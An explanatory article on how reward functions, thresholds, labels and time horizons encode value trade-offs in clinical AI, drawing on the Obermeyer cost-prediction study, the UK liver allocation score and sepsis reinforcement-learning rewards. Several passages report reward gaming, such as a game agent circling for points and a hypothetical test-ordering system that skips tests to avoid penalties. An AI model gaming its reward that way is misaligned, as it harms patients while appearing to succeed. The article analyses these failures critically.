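# Making value trade-offs explicit in reward specification for clinical AI systems

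## What does a clinical AI system optimise?

A clinical AI system is software that takes in data about a patient and returns a prediction, a recommendation or an answer to a medical question. For example, it might flag people who probably have a disease or suggest drug doses in intensive care. Its builders give it an objective, which is a quantity that training or calculation makes as large or as small as possible.

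Medicine seldom has a single goal. A treatment can lengthen a patient's life but make it miserable, and money a hospital spends on one patient can't be spent on another. An objective that covers more than one goal needs trade-off weights, numbers that set how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Reward specification means writing down this objective, including its weights. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by scoring what it does, but the same task arises for a formula that a doctor can work out on a calculator.

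### The forms an objective takes

The simplest objective is a target to predict and a measure of error. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) give the example of the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test and spares most patients a more laborious direct measurement. Its developers wanted its estimates to be close to the directly measured rate, and they had to decide how to measure closeness and how close was close enough. The article counts all three choices as value judgements.

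The Brier score is a common measure of error for models that predict the probability of a disease. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. A prediction of 20% for a patient who has the disease gives a squared error of 0.64, as does a prediction of 80% for a patient who doesn't. These two mistakes are rarely equally bad for the patient, but the Brier score weights them equally.

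Before a predicted probability can lead to action, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the probability above which the system recommends treatment or a further test. That choice reflects how much worse one error is than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5% threshold implies that missing a disease is 19 times worse than treating unnecessarily.

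When a resource is scarce, the objective may be an allocation score, which ranks people by adding up points. One example is the score for donor lungs in the United States, whose weights are public. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), lists the weights for a revised version. Expected one-year survival on the waiting list and expected five-year survival after a transplant each carry 23.6% of the available points. Another 14.2% goes to biological traits, such as blood type and height, that narrow the pool of compatible donors.

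Language models that answer medical questions get their objective less directly. Human raters rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns from the rankings to score new answers, and the developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The weights are whatever the raters had in mind when they preferred one answer to another. A rubric reward makes the weights explicit again by calculating the training score from a list of weighted criteria. For example, urging a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance might earn ten points, and plain wording two.

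### Rewards over a course of treatment

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition before the next. Reinforcement learning suits such problems. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, reviewed 46 studies of the method from the decade to 2024. They found that the studies clustered in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health, and that their number had risen sharply since 2020.

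The ingredients are the same everywhere. At each step the patient is in some state, which in practice means a summary of vital signs, test results and history. The system chooses an action, such as a dose. A reward function gives a number to that step or to its outcome, and a policy is the rule that the system learns for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, which Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write as a discounted sum:

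r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. If each step is a day, a discount factor of 0.99 makes a reward 30 days away count for about 74% of the same reward today. With 0.9 it counts for about 4%, so a policy trained that way will give almost no weight to outcomes a month away. The discount factor is therefore a trade-off weight between the patient's near and distant future, even though it looks like a technical setting.

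Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates the total future reward for each pair of state and action. Each observed step moves the relevant estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate in each state. The reward function is the procedure's only measure of how good an outcome is, so anything the designers left out of it has no weight in the choice of action.

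The goals that people care about are often hard to measure in time to be useful. Death is a clear outcome, but it comes late and is hard to trace to any one of fifty earlier decisions. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, but proxies tend to diverge from their goals when a system optimises them. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that a reward for short hospital stays can favour discharging people too early, and that a reward for taking medicine as prescribed ignores whether the medicine helps. Riachi and colleagues retell a classic example from a racing game, in which the designers rewarded points collected along the track and the program learned to circle one spot where the targets kept reappearing, never finishing the race. They see a medical version of the problem in a system that also decides which blood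 tests to order. If bad results lower its reward, it can get a higher reward by not ordering the tests.

### Learning from past records

A program can safely learn a racing game by trial and error, but trying out half-trained policies on patients is, in the words of Riachi and colleagues, "infeasible or even unethical". Developers of treatment systems therefore nearly always train on records of what clinicians did in the past. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a paper on chronic disease, describes healthcare reinforcement learning as "almost always" offline in this way.

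The developers then have a new policy that no patient has received. In off-policy evaluation, they try to estimate from the old records how that policy would have performed. The best-known technique, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done, and less to the rest. For each step of a patient's treatment, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that clinicians chose it. It then multiplies these ratios together to get the patient's weight.

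If clinicians gave a high dose to one patient in ten in some state, and the new policy would always give it, that step counts tenfold, and three such steps in a row count a thousandfold. An estimate nominally based on thousands of patients can therefore depend on only a handful. The main alternative is to build a model of how patients respond to treatment and run the new policy inside it. This gives steadier estimates, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. Some estimators combine the two approaches.

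Off-policy evaluation can produce badly wrong estimates. Riachi and colleagues describe a system for ordering blood tests whose developers compared its policy with that of clinicians and with policies that ordered tests at random. The developers estimated that a policy that ordered a test just 1% of the time would yield more information than the clinicians, who ordered tests more often. This is hardly possible, and Riachi and colleagues suspect that the developers poorly modelled how often clinicians ordered tests, since at most moments in the records nobody ordered one.

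Better statistics would not solve every problem. The sickest patients often receive different treatment for unrecorded reasons, as Zhao points out, so an aggressive treatment can look harmful because of who received it. Off-policy evaluation also measures a policy's performance in units of the reward function, so if patients would reject the weights in that function, even a flawless estimate will still show the policy doing well.

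### A weight is an exchange rate

An invented example shows how much can depend on one number. A person with diabetes takes insulin to lower blood sugar. Too much insulin makes blood sugar fall too low, which can quickly cause confusion or a blackout. Too little leaves it high, which does its damage mostly over years. A system has to choose between two dosing plans, and its reward function subtracts points for every hour that blood sugar is outside the healthy range. It subtracts 1 point for an hour of high blood sugar.

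| Plan | Low hours | High hours | Score if a low hour costs 10 | Score if a low hour costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter control | 1 | 5 | −15 | −10 |
| Looser control | 0 | 14 | −14 | −14 |

With a penalty of 10 for each low hour, looser control comes out better by one point, but with a penalty of 5, tighter control comes out better by a comfortable margin. Only the weight differs between the two columns; the patient, the data and the forecast of what each plan will do are the same.

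The break-even weight for an hour of low blood sugar is 9, since tighter control then scores −9 − 5 = −14, the same as looser control. Above 9 the system will recommend looser control, and below 9 tighter. Doubling the weights on both low and high hours would not change the recommendation, which depends only on their ratio, or how many hours of high blood sugar count as much as one hour of low. We can use glucose readings to estimate how many low hours a plan is likely to produce, but not to determine the right ratio, because how bad a low hour is depends on the patient, and perhaps on whether she drives for a living.

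Diabetes researchers have had to set an exchange rate of this kind. The glycaemia risk index summarises two weeks of glucose readings in a single number, and *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* describes how its developers chose the weights. They had 330 experienced clinicians rank the tracings of 225 adults on insulin from better to worse, then fitted a formula that predicted the rankings. The index therefore reflects the clinicians' exchange rate, and the patients had no part in the ranking. Further studies are needed to determine whether the index also predicts long-term complications.

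Other designers simply choose numbers. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, mention a cancer system with a penalty of 60 for a death and a bonus of 15 for a cure. They call such figures "somewhat arbitrary" and say it is unclear how changing them would alter the treatment. Designers can at least test this by varying the figures. Zhao wants every study to include that test as a main analysis, and argues that a team whose policy flips after a small change in the weights has "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". The insulin system has this problem if its designers cannot say whether the penalty for an hour of low glucose should be 8 or 10.

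### Probability and utility

Medicine had a vocabulary for this well before machine learning. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern combined probability and value in a single theory of decisions. According to *Decision Theory in Medicine*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) first applied such ideas to clinical problems in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*. The field that grew from this, medical decision analysis, separates an outcome's probability, the chance that it will happen, from its utility, a number for how good or bad it is to a person or group.

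Yu, Healey and colleagues show why the separation is useful with the case of a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. Two years of daily growth hormone injections might add a couple of centimetres to his height, or nothing, and carry a small risk of side effects. His doctor may think the likely gain is too slight. The boy may feel that even a chance of two centimetres is worth the injections, and the insurer may have a third opinion. They could agree on every probability and still disagree about the treatment because they attach different utilities to the same outcomes, so more evidence about growth hormone would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

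Utilities can run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Casali, Licitra and colleagues (2026), in *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside*, give the example of a patient who could survive cancer but with lasting damage from the treatment. If she would accept up to a 10% risk of death to be cured without the damage, then survival with the damage has a utility of 0.9 for her. The analyst multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each treatment, and recommends the treatment with the highest sum. Health economists do this routinely, but Casali and colleagues concede that the method has never been widely adopted at the bedside.

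Decision analysis is still useful because it shows the utility of each outcome at the end of a branch, where a patient can see a value such as 0.9 and dispute it. A trained treatment policy gives a dose without showing the utilities behind it. A doctor who reads "tighter control" on a screen cannot tell whether the system predicts very few hours of low blood glucose or gives each of those hours little weight. The doctor can check the prediction against what happens to the patient, but cannot check the weight that way. It therefore matters, for any clinical AI system, who chose the weight and whether anyone can see it.

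## Which technical choices are also ethical choices?

Most decisions in building a clinical system are purely technical, such as which database to use. A technical choice is also an ethical choice when the reasonable options would help or harm different people and more data would not settle which is right. Ghassemi and Mohamed find such choices at every stage of development, from picking a problem to monitoring the finished system, in *Machine learning and health need better values* (2022). Several choices that shape the objective look like routine matters of data and statistics.

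### What the system predicts

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By the industry's estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues) examined one of the most widely used tools.

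The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the software's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

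The score was fair to both groups as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. This is because health systems spend $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for this gap, including poor transport, mistrust and discrimination. A low bill can mean that a patient is healthy or that she rarely gets to see a doctor, and a model can predict the bill without distinguishing between the two.

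To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Among patients who automatically qualified, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models that differed only in the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table shows whose scores were in the top 3% under each label.

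| Label | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost model is best at identifying patients with high costs and the conditions model is best at identifying the sickest patients, so the choice between them depends on the programme's purpose rather than on accuracy. Predicting cost was defensible, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the ten most widely used tools. Predicting illness also has a weakness, because it assumes that the sickest patients gain most from extra help, which none of these models tests.

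The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The inputs and training method stayed the same, but the bias fell by 84% by their measure, which counts the extra chronic conditions of Black patients at a given score.

### Inputs and the measure of accuracy

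The cost software ignored race and still disadvantaged Black patients. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the kidney formula from the previous section, used race. Yu and colleagues recount that until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it for age, sex and race, with race recorded as Black or non-Black. One widely used version raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%. The developers had included race because it brought the estimates closer to directly measured kidney function.

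Doctors use the estimate to decide, among other things, who can join the waiting list for a kidney. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time once their estimate falls to 20. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same blood test result, and the formula gives both of them 18 before any adjustment for race. The non-Black patient qualifies, but the adjustment raises the Black patient's estimate to about 21, so she has to wait until her kidneys get worse.

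In 2020, major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, arguing that it caused these delays and treated race as biological. A national task force then recommended a new equation, which researchers had refitted without race.

Removing race made the estimate of kidney function less accurate, and accuracy had been the reason for including race. Doctors also use the estimate to reduce drug doses, rule out some drugs and screen people who want to donate a kidney. A lower estimate can therefore get a Black patient onto the transplant list sooner but also deny her a medicine she could have tolerated. Yu and colleagues conclude that considering only accuracy, or only some of the outcomes, is itself a value judgement.

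Even developers who care only about accuracy have to decide how to weigh one patient's error against another's. Suppose one formula is off by 2 points for nine patients in ten and by 12 points for the tenth, while another is off by 4 points for everybody. A developer who minimises average error will choose the first, because its average error is 3 points rather than 4. One patient in ten will then get an estimate that is off by 12 points instead of 4. Ghassemi and Mohamed warn that companies may neglect minorities if regulators judge technology by averages. The size of the error may also be unknown for some groups, as it was for many groups with the kidney formula, which was based on studies of mostly Black and White participants.

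### How far ahead the system looks

In the United Kingdom, many patients could usually use each liver donated after death. Before 2018, transplant authorities offered livers to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its own patients by estimated need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the national scheme that replaced this system. The scheme ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as the estimated number of extra days a patient would live over the next five years if she received a particular liver rather than staying on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

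A score like this favours older patients, even though younger patients have more years to gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The score ignores survival after the fifth year, including the decades a younger patient might live. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so the predicted survival with a transplant is close to four and a half years for nearly everyone. The scores therefore differ mainly in how long patients would survive without one. Younger patients tend to survive longer on the waiting list, which lowers their scores.

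In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups cite a modelling study that shows the size of the effect. The study applied the score to data from 1,808 patients in Edinburgh who were ill enough for the waiting list. The younger and older groups had equally severe liver disease.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Median predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
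| Median predicted survival without one | 861 days | 263 days |
| Median score | 706 | 1,317 |

The ranking of patients for a liver transplant can depend on the time horizon. In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. Over five years, a transplant gives the younger patient 2 extra years and the older patient 4, so the older patient ranks first. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 32 years and the older patient 11, which reverses the order.

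The developers chose five years because data for that period "were readily available", unlike data from longer follow-up. A patient group had objected to the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began, arguing that it understated how much younger people could gain. Younger patients had always waited longer, but BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that the gap between them and patients over 60 grew from about 40 days to 156 under the new scheme.

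NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defended it by saying that it prevents deaths on the waiting list. Its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told BBC News that livers must go to "those who are most in need". Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one did. They suspect that the improvement comes from better estimates of need, or from giving livers to the neediest patients nationwide, and that predicting survival after a transplant contributes little.

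The two sides defend different goals. If the aim is to add as many years of life as possible, the five-year limit is a mistake, and longer follow-up would help correct it. If the aim is to stop people dying on the waiting list, the limit does much less harm, but the score then mainly measures urgency, and "benefit" is a misleading name for it. Survival data can't show which aim is right. A longer horizon would also require predicting survival decades ahead, and those predictions would be far less certain.

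The scheme had another fault that was easier to classify, because it was an error of prediction whatever the scheme's goal. The score predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, using different sources of data, and the groups probably differed in other ways. In the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score, and the developers revised it in 2022.

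The age dispute also led to changes. In a 2025 draft, a review of the scheme recommended that a revised score should not use age as an unadjusted variable, according to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to the draft. By the end of that year, the review was complete and NHS Blood and Transplant was preparing to implement it, its medical director told colleagues in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025).

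### What the objective leaves out

The liver score counts days alive but does not measure quality of life. Some liver diseases cause years of misery but are unlikely to kill soon. One patient told the seven groups that constant itching had made sleep almost impossible and that she feared being sectioned before a transplant came. Another, who was 27 at transplant, had secretly planned to end their life if things got any worse. The groups want the scheme to consider quality of life on the waiting list.

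The draft review agreed that the risk of death doesn't fully capture need, but it found a lack of validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. That is an obstacle because patients may describe similar suffering very differently, and points for suffering would move some livers away from people closer to death. But leaving quality of life out gives it a weight of zero, which few people would choose if asked directly. A rough measure with a small weight might come closer to what people want.

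A developer who decides to "include quality of life" also has to choose where it enters the calculation. Counting it while patients wait gives priority to those who are suffering most. Counting it after the transplant, as health economists do with quality-adjusted life years, can mean that saving a disabled person's life earns fewer points, because a year with a disability counts for less than a year in full health. Narayanan and colleagues mention this as a side effect of quality adjustment.

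### Adding up gains to different patients

The liver score gives an extra day of life the same value whoever receives it. This is a utilitarian rule, which maximizes total benefit regardless of how that benefit is spread. Many people would spread it differently. Some would give priority to those who have lived the fewest years, while others would consider how patients became ill. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist, said that patients found the bias against the young especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older patients' disease more often came from habits such as drinking.

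Narayanan and colleagues object that prediction software makes the utilitarian answer the easy one, because days of life are simple to add up and no committee wants to set the penalty for alcohol. They don't argue that a scheme should penalise drinkers. They also see an advantage in automation, since it forces officials to write down criteria that doctors used to apply without much explanation.

A reader commenting on their essay objects that the old British system also ranked patients by a statistical formula, and that any scheme for allocating scarce organs needs some rule. The objection is fair, because going back to a simpler score would replace one principle for choosing between patients with another. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any change that favours one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group".

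The UK's rule for allocating donor hearts is a recent example that doesn't involve AI. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children in the UK used to rank behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times longer than adults. On December 2, 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts. The new rule doesn't increase the supply of hearts, so some adults will wait longer.

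### Where the threshold sits

Most diagnostic systems estimate the probability that one patient has a disease, rather than ranking patients against each other. The right decision threshold follows from the harms and benefits of acting.

Call the probability of disease p. If the patient has the disease, acting brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. If she doesn't, acting causes a harm H. The expected gain from acting is

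pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose the disease is cancer and the action is a biopsy. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, then B is 9 when H is 1, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Anyone who sets a threshold of 10% is accepting that ratio, whether or not they have thought about it. The formula also works only if the predicted probabilities are right. If only 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have cancer, doctors will do more needless biopsies than they intended.

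The same ratio can be used to compare tests. In 2006, the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which scores a test or model by its net benefit. For n patients and a threshold t, the formula is

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

A true positive is a patient with cancer who gets a biopsy because of the test, and a false positive is a patient without cancer who gets one. The last term, t/(1 − t), equals H/B. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary biopsies cancels out the benefit of finding one cancer.

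In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and two tests each give a yes-or-no result. The last two columns show net benefit per 1,000 patients, which is the number of cancers found minus a deduction for needless biopsies.

| Strategy | Cancers found | Needless biopsies | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 80 | 270 | 50 | 66 |
| Test B | 92 | 450 | 42 | 68 |
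| Biopsy everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | 53 |

Test A is better at a threshold of 10%, and test B is better at 5%. Test B finds 12 more cancers than test A but leads to 180 more needless biopsies, or 15 for each extra cancer found. Test B is therefore better for anyone who thinks missing a cancer is more than 15 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers with different views can each use the threshold they prefer. Yu and colleagues describe the method as a way to evaluate models without explicitly eliciting utilities. Researchers don't have to interview patients, but whoever chooses a threshold, or the range to plot, still chooses how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

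Thresholds can differ even when doctors measure the same thing. In Yu and colleagues' growth hormone example, a 14-year-old boy has a peak hormone level of 8. The usual cut-off for a normal result is 10 in the United States and 7 in many other countries, so his level is low by the American standard but normal by the other. A percentile cut-off, like the one in the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, instead fixes how many people qualify, regardless of how much the next person in line would gain.

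### Can developers leave the values to users?

Philosophers had argued about thresholds of this kind long before medical AI. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never fully proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists must make value judgements in their work. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

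Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. This approach suits medical software well, because a developer can report a 12% chance of cancer and let the doctor and patient apply their own threshold, which can vary between patients. The derivation above supports Jeffrey, since the probability and the ratio of harms are separate terms in it. If a tool shows well-calibrated probabilities, its developer doesn't have to choose the threshold.

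Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 12% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 12%. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000): scientists have to make judgements before they have any probability to report. In one of her examples, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Developers of cancer software face the same difficulty when they label doubtful slides for training. If they count the doubtful ones as cancer, the software's probabilities will be higher, and a doctor who sees only the final figure cannot undo this.

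The reply also doesn't apply to most of the other choices in this section. Users cannot turn a forecast of cost into a forecast of illness, or tell from five-year survival who would be alive after twenty years. They also cannot recover an outcome that nobody measured, or reduce the errors for a group neglected in the developers' measure of accuracy. Developers could give users more freedom by publishing several predictions, such as survival after one, five and ten years, but someone would still have to decide what to predict.

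Defenders of value-free science can concede part of this. They have always allowed values to guide which questions scientists ask, as long as values don't influence the answers. On that view, the manufacturer of the care-programme software was free to predict cost, provided it called the result a forecast of cost. An accurate label would help, because doctors might trust the number less as a guide to need, but they would still lack the forecast of need that the programme required.

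In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors' discretion did little to make up for a poor choice of target. The doctors saw information from patients' records as well as the risk score, and they could use their own judgement about whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors weren't solely responsible.

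An allocation system can't leave the values to its users. There are fewer livers than patients who need one, so the national list needs a single rule for comparing one patient's gain with another's. If each doctor set the weights for their own patients, the scores would not be comparable.

The reply also doesn't help when a treatment policy gives the doctor only a dose, because she gets no separate probability to apply her own values to.

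## What have treatment systems been rewarded for?

Many research teams publish their reward functions, so a doctor who sees only a recommended dose can sometimes look up the function behind it. Most published examples come from intensive care, where hospitals record patients' condition hourly and doctors often adjust treatment. Some of these functions weigh outcomes against each other in surprising ways.

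### Sepsis, from one goal to several

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Besides antibiotics, patients get intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors don't agree on the best doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, a system that suggests doses of both. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment that used its suggestions in 24 patient scenarios, summarises how it works. The system learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. Every four hours it assigns a patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

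The system received 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if the patient died, and no intermediate rewards, according to *Position*, a critical review of the field by Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024). Because survival was the only goal, rewards of 1 and −1 would have made the same policy best. Everything other than survival had a weight of zero, so the system received the same 100 points for a patient who was back at work on day 90 as for one who was still on a ventilator.

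A single reward at the end also makes learning difficult, since the records cover up to 18 four-hour steps per patient. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, built on an early version of the AI Clinician and added points along the way. They used two signs of a patient's condition. The SOFA score rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24, where higher is worse. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. For each step, the reward was

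−0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

with a further −0.025 if the SOFA score was above zero and had not changed. Surviving intensive care earned 15 points and dying cost 15. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so lactate could never add or subtract more than 2 points in one step.

Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients and chose these so that the intermediate rewards would not eclipse the final one. They give no reason for the relative weights of SOFA and lactate. A rise in lactate of 1 millimole per litre lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, the same as a 12-point rise in the SOFA score, which can happen only if at least three organ systems get worse.

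Other teams tried different reward signals. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (2018) used a statistical estimate of the odds of dying in hospital, updated at each step, and noted that there was "relatively little clinical literature" on what to optimise in sepsis. Several researchers reviewed the AI Clinician, and its developers published a more detailed account in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

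Luo and colleagues tested a reward based on the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which hospitals calculate from vital signs. They rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1, subtracted it at every step and subtracted 1 more if the patient died. In their view this removes the need to tune weights between the components, but the reward still weights death the same as one step at the maximum score. Suppose one patient spends two steps at 0.5 and dies, while another spends ten steps at 0.3 and recovers. Ignoring the discount, the first totals −2 and the second −3, so the patient who died receives the higher reward. Such totals are realistic, because clinicians' actual treatment averaged −4.39 under this reward and death can account for at most 1 point of that.

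### When do extra terms only help learning?

Developers can defend terms like these by saying that nobody values a SOFA score for its own sake, and that the points along the way only help the program find the policy that saves the most lives. Researchers call this technique reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that it is harmless if the extra points take a particular form.

The developers first choose a function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, such as a higher number for a healthier patient. Each step then earns extra points equal to

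γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Over two steps, the discounted extra points are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state cancels out. However long the stay, only the first and last states remain, and if the developers set Φ to zero at the end, the extra points add up to −Φ(s₀). The patient's condition on arrival fixes that number before the first decision, so the extra points change every policy's total by the same amount and don't affect which policy is best.

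The main SOFA term in Raghu and colleagues' reward comes close to this form, since a rise and an equal fall cancel out except for the discount. But the final SOFA score still affects the total, and the lactate term doesn't fit the form. If lactate jumps by 3 in one step, the lactate term subtracts 2.0 points. If lactate then falls by 1 in each of the next three steps, the term adds 4.6. The patient's lactate is back where it started, but the total reward is about 2.6 points higher than if it had never changed. In principle, a system could choose a treatment that causes a sharp spike and a slow recovery over one that keeps lactate steady.

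Even when the points have the right form, the proof concerns only the best policy, which a program would find if it had accurate estimates for every state and action. With data from a few thousand patients, shaping can change which policy the program finds, which is the reason for using it. *medR* (2026) builds its reward for intensive care from potential functions, so the guarantee is more likely to apply to it than to a set of hand-picked bonuses.

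Some developers may want to count a second goal because they think a week of organ failure is bad for a patient even if she survives it. They can't do this with a shaping term that meets Ng's condition, because the guarantee is that such a term won't change which policy is best. They need a trade-off weight, which can change the best policy, and they need a reason for its size.

### Points for starting vasopressin

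Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors normally raise it with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, but randomised trials haven't settled when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start vasopressin. The study, OVISS, covered 14,453 patients already on norepinephrine at 232 American hospitals. The researchers trained the system on 3,608 patients in California. For each hour, it chose whether to start vasopressin or wait.

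The researchers then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients elsewhere. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to recommend starting vasopressin while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute against the doctors' 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were about 19% lower for those whose doctors had acted as the rule recommended (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

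The reward combined survival with four signs of improvement. *OVISS*, a review on the critical care research website The Bottom Line, lists the points.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death, counted in the final hour | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower SOFA score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Blood pressure back to at least 65 over the next four hours | +1 |
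| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

The reviewer, Hrishee Vaidya, finds these values arbitrary and illustrates the problem with two patients. Ignoring the other reward terms, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns 24 points, and one who dies after 44 hours also earns 24 (44 − 20). The study also used a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, which makes the comparison worse because the penalty for death comes late and so shrinks the most. The survivor then earns 21.4 points. The patient who died earns 35.7 for her 44 hours and loses 13.0 for her death, which leaves 22.8, more than the survivor.

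In practice, a patient who recovers quickly will usually earn more from the other terms, so the reward wouldn't simply favor death. But the researchers ended each patient's record once she had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, had left intensive care or had reached 120 hours. Oddly, the hourly points therefore stop after a quick recovery but continue for a patient who is still in shock on the fifth day.

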